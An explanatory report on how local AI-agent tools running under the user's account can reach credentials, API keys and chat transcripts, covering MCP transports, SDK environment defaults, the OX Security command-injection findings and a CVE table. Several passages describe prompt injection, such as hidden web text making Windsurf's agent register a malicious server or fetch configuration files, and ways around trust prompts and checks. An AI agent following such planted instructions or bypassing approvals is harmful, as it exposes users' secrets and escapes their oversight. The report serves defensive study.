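# How AI agents' local tools can expose credentials, API keys and chat histories

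## Agents, local tools and the secrets around them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software, called the agent's tools, carries them out. Many of these tools run on the user's own computer and under the user's own account, where passwords, access keys and saved conversations are also stored. Even a code formatter, which needs no password to tidy the spacing and line breaks of source code, can end up able to read all of this data.

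This setup is common among programmers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor that measured nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that 50.8% of developers had installed at least one Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is the open standard that agents use to connect to tools and data. The share is presumably lower among other office workers, though Canale and Soulis see the same kinds of agent spreading to analysts, marketers and managers.

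### From a model's output to a tool call

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act as well as reply. When the model's reply contains a request for an action, the software around the model uses a tool to carry it out and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. Canale and Soulis count a program as an agent if it calls a language model, runs this kind of loop and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command shell, the file system or a browser. Commercial products like Claude Code and home-made scripts of a few dozen lines can both meet this definition.

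Some tools only fetch information, by searching or reading a file. Others change something, by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) call these retrieval tools and execution tools. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, in which tools that change things rose from 27% to 65% of usage.

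A tool call is a short structured message. In the weather example in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Architecture overview*, the request contains the tool's name and two arguments, San Francisco and imperial units, and the reply is a line of text giving 68°F and partly cloudy skies. Before any call, the application fetches a list of the available tools, with a name, a description and a schema of accepted inputs for each, and makes it available to the model. The model chooses from this list without inspecting the program behind an entry, and nothing in the entry limits what that program may do to the machine. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 21,097 MCP servers, calls the entry a tool's declared contract and points out that MCP leaves server and application developers to enforce any limit on the files each tool may access.

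### Who does what in MCP

Before Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, every model provider needed a custom connector for every data source, according to *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025). Connecting M providers to N sources therefore took M × N connectors. With MCP, each provider and each source implements the shared protocol once, which reduces the total to about M + N implementations.

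MCP has three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. It keeps the conversation, sends it to the model, asks for the user's consent and passes on the tool calls. The host creates one client for each tool server, and that client handles only the connection to that server. The server is the program that offers the tools. The model has no direct access to files or databases, since all its requests go through the host.

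The designers meant this arrangement to keep tools apart. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the version of the standard dated 28 July 2026, says that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and that the full history stays with the host. This rule covers messages, so a host that follows it sends the formatter only the code to be formatted. But the formatter is also a running program, and it can read files through the operating system without sending the host a message. If the host has saved the conversation to disk, the formatter could read the saved copy even if every message between them follows the rule.

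### Local and remote tools

A tool server can run in two places. With the stdio transport, it runs on the user's machine. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, the client launches the server as a subprocess, a program started by another program. The client writes each request as a single line of text to the subprocess's standard input and reads the answers from its standard output. These streams are a basic way for programs on the same computer to exchange text. A program run this way is a local tool process. When the work is over, the client closes the input stream, waits for the process to exit, and ends it by force if it does not.

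The other transport, Streamable HTTP, carries the same messages over a network to a server that usually runs on someone else's machine. The official server for Sentry, an error-monitoring service, works this way. A remote server typically serves many clients at once, whereas a local tool process typically serves one.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol changed a good deal for remote servers, mainly by making the protocol stateless (Model Context Protocol, *2026-07-28 release candidate*, 2026). Each request now carries everything the server needs to answer it, but local tools still start as subprocesses of the client.

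Whether a tool server runs remotely or on the user's laptop makes a large difference to which secrets it can reach. A remote server receives what the client sends and can fetch whatever the user's sign-in allows, which can include an entire mailbox, but it cannot directly open files on the laptop. A local server "runs with your user account permissions", according to the official documentation, which Canale and Soulis quote. It inherits the account's access even if its task requires less. Approving a tool call does not narrow these inherited permissions. In the typical local deployment that Huang and colleagues describe, the approval prompt controls whether a call with the stated arguments goes ahead, while the process behind it keeps the user's general access to files.

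Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) recommends stdio for local servers because it limits access to the client that started them, so another program cannot simply connect to the formatter and send it commands. This protection is easy to misread, because it does not limit what the tool itself can read. For that, the same guidance advises launching local servers in a sandbox (an enforced limit on what a process may use).

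The word "server" is confusing because it suggests a distant computer. Gaire and colleagues report a developer's complaint that the term blurs the distinction between local executables and remote services, which misleads people about what each may do. In the den.dev blog post *Old Security Rakes In New MCP Yards*, the author suggests dropping the acronym "MCP" and reading "local binary" or "remote API" instead, depending on which is meant. In those terms, adding a local tool to an agent is installing a program, with the same risks as installing any other.

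### Credentials and where they end up

A credential is any secret that grants access, such as a password. An API key is a secret string that a program presents to use a service on someone's account. An access token is used similarly, but a service issues it after a sign-in or an approval, often for limited purposes and a limited time. A private key is the secret half of a mathematically linked pair, and its holder can use it to prove an identity without sending it. A copy of any of these usually works as well as the original. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) uses the term "ambient bearer secrets" for credentials that work from anywhere and that the agent, its subprocesses and other code on the machine can all read.

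*Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which provide tools to agents. Of these servers, 88% required credentials and 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, the standard procedure in which the user signs in with the service and the service issues a token to the program. A static key generally stays valid until someone cancels it, so a thief may be able to use it for months.

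The Model Context Protocol (MCP) handles authentication at the transport layer, as Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) explains, so how a tool receives its credential depends on the transport. Under the MCP specification, servers that support authorization and use an HTTP-based transport should follow its OAuth procedure. Servers on stdio should instead take their credentials from the environment. This usually means an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. The user commonly writes the key into the agent's configuration file, next to the tool's entry, and the host passes it to the tool at launch.

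Canale and Soulis list such configuration files for Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Codex, Visual Studio Code and Cursor. The files are stored in the user profile, the folder where an operating system keeps one person's settings and documents, and many applications also read configuration files from inside a project. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends supplying API keys through environment variables rather than writing them into a tool's code or sending them through the protocol. For production systems, it recommends a secrets manager over environment variables. A secrets manager is a service that stores credentials and releases them on request.

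Credentials also collect unintentionally in transcripts, the stored records of agent sessions, which contain the prompts, replies, tool calls and tool output. Agents keep transcripts so that users can resume sessions later. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent writes its transcript into files that its own tools can modify. A developer who pastes a key into a prompt to get past an error has therefore probably also saved it to disk, in a file that few people think of as holding secrets.

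### Indirect exposure

An attacker has command execution when they can make a machine run a command of their choice. The command runs with the permissions of the program the attacker compromised, and a local tool process normally has the user's permissions. The process's reach is everything it can then read or use, directly or through credentials it finds.

A different kind of attack, prompt injection, targets the model through text that an agent reads and wrongly obeys, such as an instruction hidden in a web page. Kim and colleagues define an indirect form, in which the attacker never interacts with the agent and only plants the text where the agent will find it.

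Indirect exposure means that an attacker can get at a secret by a route nobody granted. Suppose a user trusts a database tool with a password. If an attacker obtains the password through a flaw in that tool, the exposure is direct. It is indirect if the attacker gets the password through the formatter, which nobody chose to trust with it. The formatter can get the password only because both programs run under one account and the operating system decides by account which files a program may open.

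An agent compromised by prompt injection may use a legitimate file-reading tool to fetch a configuration file. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, any credential the user can access becomes accessible to an agent under an attacker's control. But an unknown program running locally "doesn't need prompt injection to exfiltrate data", according to the den.dev post, because it can take the data itself without involving the model.

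This second possibility weakens some safeguards that users might rely on. Training a model to refuse to handle passwords does not help if no request for a password passes through the model. The approval prompt does not help either, because the user is approving only the formatting of a file. Someone reading the transcript afterwards might find only a call to the formatter and a formatted file.

### An invented laptop

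In a hypothetical example, a developer's laptop already holds two credentials: a cloud key that gives access to the company's rented servers and storage, and a token for the team's code repository. The developer then installs an agent and connects three local tools to it over stdio. The first is a formatter, which needs no secret. The second queries a database and has a password for it. The third connects to the team's ticket tracker, where colleagues record bugs and tasks, and has an access token.

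The password and the ticket-tracker token are stored in the agent's configuration, outside the project folder, which is sensible because nobody will accidentally publish them with the code. Two other credentials remain in the transcripts of past sessions, where the developer pasted them into prompts.

| Credential | Where it sits | What needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud key | The developer's home folder | The developer's cloud programs |
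| Source-repository token | The developer's home folder | The developer's version-control program |
| Database password | The agent's configuration | The database tool |
| Ticket-tracker token | The agent's configuration | The ticket-tracker connector |
| Two pasted credentials | Transcripts of past sessions | Jobs finished long ago |

The formatter does not appear in the right-hand column because it is the only one of the three tools with no secret of its own. The attacker compromises the formatter, which runs without a sandbox, and can then run commands on the laptop as the developer.

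## What a local tool can read once it is running

The attacker on the hypothetical laptop gains whatever access the formatter already had. The formatter inherited nearly all of that access at startup from the program that launched it.

### How the process starts

When the developer opens the agent, the host application reads its configuration and starts the program named in the formatter's entry. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the specification page for this kind of connection, has detailed rules for exchanging messages with the program and shutting it down. It doesn't specify which account the program should run under or which files it may open, so the operating system's defaults apply.

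On Windows, macOS and Linux, a new process normally runs under the account of the program that started it, so the formatter has the developer's permissions. The operating system doesn't ask for a password because the account gains no new permissions. The formatter cannot open another user's private files on the laptop, and it cannot change protected parts of the system without an administrator's approval. But these limits don't protect the developer's credentials, which are all inside the developer's own account.

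Some launch settings that look like restrictions only help a tool find files in a particular folder and do not prevent it from opening files elsewhere. According to Model Context Protocol's *client/stdio*, the reference page for the protocol's TypeScript software, a tool starts in the client's current folder unless the client chooses another one. Anthropic's Claude Code also gives each local server the location of the project folder.

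Naming a folder in a tool's configuration doesn't by itself restrict the tool to that folder. The Model Context Protocol debugging guide gives an example of a file-system server that receives the path of one data folder when it starts. The server's own code has to keep requests within that folder because the operating system doesn't treat the path as a boundary, so an attacker who can run commands inside the server's process can ignore the restriction.

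### Which environment variables it receives

Each process also starts with a set of environment variables. If the host's variables include a credential, the tool may get a copy without opening a file. Whether it does depends largely on which software development kit (SDK), or code library, the host's developers used to connect to tools, because the official MCP SDKs have different defaults.

According to *stdio*, the Model Context Protocol's reference page for that transport, the Python SDK's client gives a tool only a fixed list of environment variables that the developers consider safe, plus any that the user has configured for that tool. The TypeScript SDK also uses a safe list if the client specifies no environment.

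Unlike the other two SDKs, the C# SDK before version 2.0 gives a local server every environment variable of the program that starts it. Model Context Protocol's *Transports* explains this behavior and warns that access keys for Amazon's cloud, GitHub and OpenAI "automatically flow into the child process" if they are present. Developers can instead pass only a safe list of variables, like the one in the other two SDKs, with the locations of programs, the home folder and standard system directories. The documentation recommends considering this for third-party servers, but some tools need other variables, such as the address of a company's network proxy, and may fail to start without them.

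A Go program passes its whole environment to a new process unless the programmer specifies one. The example client that Model Context Protocol published with an early release of its Go SDK starts its server with Go's standard command and specifies no environment. A client copied from this example would probably pass every environment variable to the server, unless the SDK filters them.

According to the debugging guide, stdio servers inherit "only a limited subset" of environment variables. This is true of the Python and TypeScript SDKs, but not of every SDK. To know which variables a particular agent passes on, a user would have to find out which SDK its developers used and whether they changed the default.

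Many command-line set-ups load the developer's cloud key into the terminal's environment. If the developer starts the agent from such a terminal, the formatter receives the key at launch with the C# default but not with the Python default. The formatter does not receive the database password in either case, because the developer configured it for the database tool alone and the host adds it only to that tool's environment.

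Filtering environment variables is worthwhile, mainly to prevent accidents. It can stop a non-malicious formatter from including the cloud key in a crash report. It helps much less against an attacker who can run commands, because the key usually came from a file in the home folder, which the formatter can also read. Linux also usually lets a program read the environment that other programs under the same account started with.

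### Which files and network addresses are open to it

Because the formatter runs under the developer's account, it can read most of the home folder, including source code, documents, the agent's configuration, old transcripts and the places where command-line programs save their logins.

File permissions and disk encryption, two common precautions, give little protection against a local tool. Making a file readable only by its owner keeps out other accounts, but the formatter runs as the owner. Disk encryption protects a laptop stolen while switched off, but once the developer has logged in, the operating system decrypts files for any program the account is allowed to run.

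An ordinary desktop program can also usually connect to any network address that the laptop can reach, including internal company sites when the developer is on the company's private network. This includes services that accept connections only from the laptop itself, such as a test database. Developers often leave these services without a password because nobody outside the machine can connect to them, but the formatter can because it runs on the same machine.

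The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes an attack in which a malicious server tricks an agent's client into sending requests to local databases, administration panels and internal services. The guidance also lists cloud providers' metadata service as a target. A rented machine can obtain its own credentials from this service, so it is a concern mainly when the agent runs on a cloud machine. A compromised local tool can make all of these requests itself, without tricking the client.

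Open network access also gives the attacker a way to send out what the tool has read. A formatter has little reason to contact the internet, but a desktop operating system does not distinguish it from programs that do.

### Why the account decides

Granting access by account goes back to computers that many people shared. The main danger then was that one user would read or damage another's files, and the system treated any program a person ran as acting for that person. This was reasonable when people wrote their own programs or got them from the computer's operators.

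Account-based permissions are also convenient because they let a text editor, a compiler and a backup program use the same files without separate approval. Agents benefit from this as much as other software does. Anthropic describes local stdio servers as ideal for tools that "need direct system access", so the broad access is part of the reason people run tools locally.

Phones came later, with app stores full of programs from strangers, and their designers isolated apps from one another. Android gives each app its own user identity, so the old barrier between users now separates apps. Each iPhone app likewise has its own private storage. On either system, a formatter could not simply open another app's saved conversations.

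Desktop systems have adopted parts of this approach. Since 2019, macOS has asked for permission before a program reads the Desktop, Documents or Downloads folder. But the permission often belongs to the application that launched the program, so a tool started from a terminal can use an approval the user once gave the terminal. This protection generally does not cover the hidden settings folders where command-line programs keep their credentials. Windows and Linux can also isolate individual applications, but only those packaged or launched for isolation, and a typical local tool is an ordinary command-line program.

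System keychains store passwords in encrypted form, but they also differ in whether they stop other programs from requesting those passwords. The macOS keychain can record which applications may read an item and prompt the user before giving another one access. The standard Windows encryption service protects data by user account, so any program running under that account can normally have the data decrypted. On many Linux desktops, the keyring unlocks at login and then answers requests from any program in the session. A keychain is still safer than a plain file, because a program that only copies the home folder gets the keychain's passwords in encrypted form.

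### What an approval prompt covers

Approval prompts govern the model's tool calls, not what a tool's program does on its own, and the way hosts issue them explains why.

Model Context Protocol's guidance requires any client that offers one-click set-up of local servers to show the user the exact command in full, label it as potentially dangerous and wait for explicit approval. The guidance recommends running the server in a sandbox but does not require it. Once approved, the program starts with the permissions of the user's account, so that single approval in effect covers everything the program might do.

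Each later prompt covers a single tool call. Gaire and colleagues write that the host intercepts the model's request and either asks the user to approve it or checks it against a policy before passing it to the server. They report that current research treats the human check as the primary, and often the only, defence against the risks of agents.

The host can do this only for requests that pass through it, and the formatter's own file reads do not. The specification allows a stdio server to send back results, progress reports and other notifications, but does not require it to report which files it has opened. The host therefore receives no read request that it could show the user or block.

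The formatter's process starts before the first tool call and normally runs until the client shuts it down, so it can read files while the user is typing or away from the desk. If the developer rejects a call, the host doesn't send it, but the process keeps running. If the process stops unexpectedly, the specification recommends that the client restart it.

Approval prompts are still useful when an agent has obeyed a hidden instruction. If the agent tries to read a configuration file through a file-reading tool, the prompt may show the file's name, and an attentive user can refuse.

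### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sets out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, and they compared it to the military rule of "need-to-know".

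The compromised formatter is a failure of least privilege. It needs only the code it formats and perhaps a file of style settings, but it can reach everything the developer's account can access. Once attackers control the program, they can use its permissions directly, without having to deceive anyone. The damage depends on how much access the program had beyond what it needed.

Norm Hardy described the other problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also contained the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

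Nobody had taken over the compiler, and its code worked as written. It held permissions from both the system's operators and the user, and had no way to determine which should apply to a given file name. Hardy's solution was capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

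A tricked agent is a confused deputy in this sense, because it uses the user's permissions to follow instructions an outsider has planted. Kim and colleagues list this risk as "wrong instruction following". Capabilities are hard to apply here because the user's request and the outsider's instruction both reach the model as text. *MCP-38* points out that MCP itself does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data.

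The two ideas call for different remedies. The formatter never needed access to the home folder, so removing that access hardly affects the user. An agent that answers email does need the mailbox, so someone could still trick it into misusing the mailbox. Least privilege would only limit the harm to that mailbox.

A tool that nobody has compromised can also become a confused deputy. If a file-reading tool opens any path the agent supplies, and the agent follows an outsider's instructions, the tool will use the account's permissions to fetch a file for that outsider.

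The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guidance uses "confused deputy" in a narrower sense, for servers that connect many clients to an outside service, where an attacker's client can benefit from consent the user gave earlier. This is an instance of Hardy's problem, but it concerns OAuth sign-ins and has little to do with files on a laptop.

### How the MCP-38 taxonomy classifies credential theft

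The second threat in the *MCP-38* taxonomy is MCP-02, "Credential Theft / Token Theft". Under STRIDE, a widely used scheme with six types of threat, it counts as both information disclosure and spoofing, because the attacker learns a secret and can then pose as its owner. The derivation of this entry starts from OAuth tokens stored on the client, which is narrow given that far more MCP servers rely on static keys than on OAuth.

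*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a more secure version of the protocol, defines credential theft more broadly, as extracting "API keys, tokens, or credentials from the execution environment" for long-term unauthorized access. This definition fits the formatter's case better because it includes any credentials the process can find in its environment.

The grouping in *MCP-38* is also a slightly awkward fit. The paper sorts threats by the kind of remedy they need and places MCP-02 with problems of identity, trust and supply chain, for which the remedies are mainly cryptographic controls, such as signed packages, and secure coding. A signature can show that the formatter came from its real developer, but a genuine formatter with a flaw in it still has access to the whole home folder. The cause of the exposure is closer to MCP-05, "Excessive Permissions / Overexposure",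 which the taxonomy groups under access control. But even MCP-05 refers to tools that request more access than they need, whereas a local tool gets the account's access without requesting anything.

### The same tool in four settings

The user can change what the formatter inherits by running it somewhere else, often in a container, which gives a program its own separate view of the file system. The user decides which of the laptop's folders to attach to the container, and this choice matters more than the container itself. The comparison below assumes ordinary container settings and the six credentials on the invented laptop.

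| Where the tool runs | Laptop files it can read | Environment variables it receives | Credentials within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's account | Nearly everything the user can open | A safe list or the host's full set, depending on the SDK | All six |
| In a container with the home folder attached | The whole home folder | Those the user passes in | All six |
| In a container with only the project folder | The project folder | Those the user passes in | None, unless the user passes one in or keeps one in the project |
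| On a remote server | None directly | Those of the remote machine | Only what the client sends or the user grants |

If the home folder is attached to the container, the formatter has almost the same access as it would without a container. The container blocks the rest of the laptop's file system and usually the keychain, but the configuration, transcripts and saved logins are all in the home folder. People attach the whole folder because it is easy and nothing breaks. A user who knows only that the tool "runs in a container" could reasonably believe it is isolated.

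With only the project folder attached, the formatter can do its job without being able to reach any of the six credentials. It can still read all the source code in the project and, under ordinary settings, connect to the internet, so it could leak confidential code.

Running the database tool in a container would help less, because the tool needs its password and a connection to the database wherever it runs. An attacker who compromises the tool gets both, but the container would keep that attacker away from the other five credentials.

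Moving the ticket-tracker connector to a remote server would take it off the laptop. The server's operator would then have access to the team's tickets, and possibly to those of many other customers. The developer could not check how well the operator protects that access.

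## How a local tool comes to run an attacker's commands

An attacker can supply a malicious local tool, exploit a flaw in a genuine one, or change the configuration that determines which program the agent starts. The last route is the least obvious because a settings file looks like data rather than code. An outsider may be able to change the configuration through an online service's settings page, a downloaded project that includes its own settings, or hidden text that causes the agent to edit the file.

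### Malicious packages and flawed tools

Many local tools are packages of code that users download from a public registry. Starting one runs whatever its author put in it. In the words of the Model Context Protocol's security policy, "a malicious server already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run".

An attacker can publish a package with a name similar to a popular one, or take over a legitimate publisher's account and release a harmful update. Some agent configurations fetch the newest version of a tool whenever it starts, so the formatter on the hypothetical laptop could become malicious without the developer installing anything. Cantina, a security company, advises organizations to specify the exact version and source of each package instead.

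Getting a tool listed in a registry of MCP servers is easy. The security company OX Security submitted a harmless test tool to 11 registries, and nine accepted it, according to its April 2026 report, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*. The nine accepted it without a security review, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. The test did not measure how many people would have installed the tool.

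A genuine tool can also contain a flaw that an outsider can exploit. For example, the formatter reads source code that strangers may have written. If it handles a malformed file badly, that file could make it run commands.

Some flaws expose a credential without running any commands. Before version 2.0.24, Amazon's tool server for its MQ message service did not sufficiently restrict the addresses it would connect to. AWS's *CVE-2026-18655* (2026) warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to make the server send its login details or access tokens to an address the attacker chooses.

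### The command in the configuration

A stdio tool's configuration entry contains a program's name and the arguments to start it with. OX Security found that the official MCP SDKs run whatever command appears there, whether or not it starts a tool.

The researchers found this in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that lets users add their own tools. They entered ordinary operating-system commands in place of a tool, and the application returned an error because no MCP server had responded. "The error was returned to the user; the command ran anyway," they wrote, as quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. They first suspected a library from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, but then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's MCP code.

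A client can find out whether a program supports MCP only by starting it and sending it a message. By the time the client reports a failure, a short command may have finished running. Any check to prevent this has to happen before the program starts, and the SDKs leave that check to the application.

OX Security reports the same behaviour in the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust SDKs. Other researchers had already reported individual cases, including flaws in the code editor Cursor and the chat application LibreChat. OX Security traced these cases to a common origin. It began its work in November 2025 and sent vendors more than 30 reports before publishing on 15 April 2026.

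### How outsiders reached the configuration

None of this matters much if only the laptop's owner can edit the configuration. The vulnerable products had let someone else influence it, and OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts them into four families. (The main report also counts four, but has the registries as one of them.)

The largest group is web applications with a settings page for adding tools. Anyone who can use that page on a shared server can run commands on the server. LangFlow, an open-source program for building agents, gave a session token to any visitor, so an attacker did not need to log in. Bisheng, a similar platform, required an account but let anyone register for one. GPT Researcher normally runs on the user's own machine, but a malicious web page could reach it if the user opened that page in a browser.

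Flowise and Upsonic, two other agent platforms, had anticipated the problem and accepted only certain programs, such as those that run Python code or install packages. This didn't work, because some of the approved programs can run other commands. Flowise then blocked the options that made this possible. Obsidian Security's *1-Click RCE in Flowise (CVE-2026-40933)* describes another way around the new checks. Obsidian expected an endless series of such fixes, so it did not report this bypass to Flowise separately.

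Obsidian Security also found that a Flowise user could trigger the command just by importing a workflow someone else had shared. Flowise has to start each tool to display the actions it offers, so the import ran the command before the user had saved or run anything.

In another family of flaws, the settings page offered only remote connections, but the server behind it still accepted requests to start a local program. Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, had this flaw after its developers removed the option from the page but not from the server.

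The remaining family affects coding agents on people's own machines. Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, let the agent edit its own tool configuration. According to *CVE-2026-30615* (2026) in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, hidden instructions in web content could make Windsurf register a malicious local server, which then ran without further action by the user. OX Security calls this a "zero-click" attack. The term is a little too strong, since in the demonstration in its *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the victim visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt from it.

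OX Security also includes Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot in this family, but each requires at least one user action before the agent can change the configuration. An earlier flaw in Cursor had also let injected instructions add a tool. Cantina reports that Cursor fixed this by stopping the agent from writing to configuration files without approval.

### How many systems are at risk

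OX Security counted 7,000 servers on public internet addresses with the stdio transport active. It estimated the total number of vulnerable installations by extrapolating from that count, according to VentureBeat. OX Security gave the estimate as "up to 200,000", but VentureBeat's headline left out "up to".

The 150 million figure counts package downloads. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* calls it plausible but unverified, and notes that automated build systems and mirror sites inflate such totals. One company's build system may download the same package many times a day, so the number of people or machines involved must be far smaller.

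Even the count of 7,000 may include servers that strangers cannot use to run commands, because a server can have stdio active and still keep them away from its configuration. OX Security's count of LangFlow installations is narrower and more informative. It found over 915 of them through Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. Because LangFlow let any visitor in, those installations were probably open to attack unless their operators had added their own protection.

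The strongest evidence is OX Security's test on live services, in which it ran commands on six platforms with real customers, in some cases without even an ordinary account. It reached Letta's production servers, among others. Its advisory also describes the production servers of DocsGPT, a document assistant, as vulnerable, and says that both companies have since fixed their official sites. The test proves that working businesses had exposed this feature to outsiders, but not how common the mistake is.

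### Which products have fixes

Many of the flaws have a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. OX Security's main report lists ten in a table, but it gives CVE-2026-33224 for both Bisheng and Jaaz, an open-source design agent. Jaaz's number is CVE-2026-30616, which appears in both OX Security's advisory and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30616* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The evidence for Bisheng's number is weaker, since Vulners' *CVE-2026-33224* (2026) links it to Bisheng through press coverage.

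More CVEs followed the original ten. OSV's *CVE-2026-54449* (2026), published in August, covers LangBot, a platform for chat bots. In the table below, "no fix listed" means OX Security's advisory names no corrected version.

| Product | CVE | What an attacker needed | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Access to the settings page, or a user who opens a malicious web page | No fix listed |
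| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | An ordinary account | Fixed in 1.83.7, which limits the feature to administrators |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Access to the settings page | No fix listed |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Access to the settings page | No fix listed |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | An account, open to anyone | Patched, according to OX Security |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Network access | No fix listed |
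| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Access to the settings page | No fix listed |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | The ability to define a task | Warning added in 0.72.0 |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | An account, or a user who imports a malicious workflow | Extra checks, which Obsidian Security got around |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Web content that the agent reads | Fixed, according to Obsidian Security |
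| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | A network request | Patched, according to OX Security |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | An ordinary account | Affects 4.10.7 and earlier |

Obsidian Security says that Windsurf acknowledged the flaw and fixed it, but OX Security's table lists the flaw only as "reported". VentureBeat could not confirm a fix as of 1 May 2026, and the US government's entry lists no fix.

The LangFlow and Letta flaws have no CVE numbers from this research. OX Security reported the LangFlow flaw on 11 January 2026 and did not receive a direct acknowledgement until 18 March. OX's advisory still lists every version as vulnerable, and VentureBeat described the protection as partial.

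GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Langchain-Chatchat and Jaaz lack a fix partly because their maintainers, according to Obsidian Security, regard the behaviour as normal for a program that one person runs locally. Users who put these tools on the internet therefore have to add their own access controls.

### Anthropic's reply and the dispute over responsibility

OX Security wanted Anthropic to change the official SDKs so that every project built on them would be protected. It suggested having developers list the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from that list. It also proposed a milder option, a setting with "unsafe" in its name that developers would have to turn on before an application could start arbitrary commands.

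Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". It told OX Security, in a statement quoted by ITPro, that it did not consider this a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". This is a reasonable answer for a coding agent that asks before it edits the configuration, but it doesn't address LangFlow, where a stranger could supply the command through a web page without anyone's approval.

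The broader position usually attributed to Anthropic is that stdio is a secure default and that developers are responsible for checking input. VentureBeat notes that this wording comes from OX Security, but the MCP project's own documents express a similar position. Cantina quotes the sentence "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution" from the maintainers' meeting notes of 31 March 2026. The project's security policy adds that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs local servers with reduced permissions is responsible for enforcing that limit.

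A good argument for this view is that stdio is meant to start programs on the user's machine, including ones the SDK's developers have never heard of. On this view, anyone who can edit the configuration has the authority to run programs there. VentureBeat also gives the technical objection that a restriction in the SDK would either break the feature or move the problem into the launched program. Patch Day Alert reports that ARMO, another security company, compared stdio to installing a software package and argued that OX Security had mistaken normal operating-system behaviour for a design flaw.

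The Flowise case supports part of the objection, because attackers there misused approved programs. They could do the same if the SDKs restricted only program names. OX Security's proposed fixed list would be stronger if each entry covered the whole command, including its arguments, because an outsider could then choose only among approved commands. Such a list would be less convenient for people who write their own tools, and it would need a way to approve those tools.

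So many separate teams made the same mistake that it is hard to blame each of them alone. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, told VentureBeat that this "stops being a developer mistake" and becomes a "distributed failure mode". A setting labelled unsafe would have warned developers when they connected a public form to a command launcher, though it would not have blocked any attack by itself.

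Obsidian Security proposes a test that resolves most of the disagreement between Anthropic and OX Security. Under this test, stdio is a vulnerability when a less trusted person or file can influence which program a more trusted system starts, and no access control, isolation or explicit approval prevents it. Anthropic is therefore right that the developer who adds a formatter to a personal laptop doesn't create a vulnerability, because the developer already has the right to run that program. OX Security is right about a shared platform that lets any account holder choose a program for the company's server to run.

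Coding agents fall between the two, since the risk depends on the quality of the approval. VentureBeat argues that clicking "approve" is not informed consent if the prompt shows a change to a file without explaining that the change will start a program. The proposal that led to MCP's consent rule for one-click installation also warned that users may grow comfortable running commands labelled as MCP servers without examining them.

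Some vendors rejected OX Security's reports, saying their services run such commands in a sandbox, away from other customers' data. OX Security agrees that this protects the data but notes that attackers could still use the vendors' computers for free, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio nine days after OX Security first contacted it in January 2026. The researchers said "This change didn't fix anything", while Rees called it a meaningful step. VentureBeat reported that, as of May 2026, the official SDKs did not restrict commands, and the July version of the protocol did not change how local tools are launched.

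The project's Security Interest Group is also working on how a client can verify a server's identity. Model Context Protocol lists signed identity statements as part of that work. These statements could help against impostor packages, but a platform that accepts commands from strangers would still need to restrict who can supply them.

### Projects that bring their own tools

A software project can contain settings for an agent alongside its source code. Teams share these settings so that everyone who opens the project gets the same tools. A developer who downloads a stranger's project may therefore also download an instruction to start a program the stranger chose. Coding agents usually guard against this by asking whether the user trusts the folder, but several flaws have weakened that safeguard.

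A bug in Claude Code let a project's code run before the user accepted the trust prompt, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025). The user only had to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 1.0.111. An October 2025 assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) recorded no known exploitation.

A different Claude Code flaw, from March 2026, let a project's settings select a mode that skips permission checks, and the user would enter that mode without seeing the trust prompt, according to OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026). Anthropic has fixed this flaw too, and users with automatic updates received both fixes.

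OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent for the command line, ran the commands in a project's MCP entries at startup without the user's approval, according to The Hacker News (2025).

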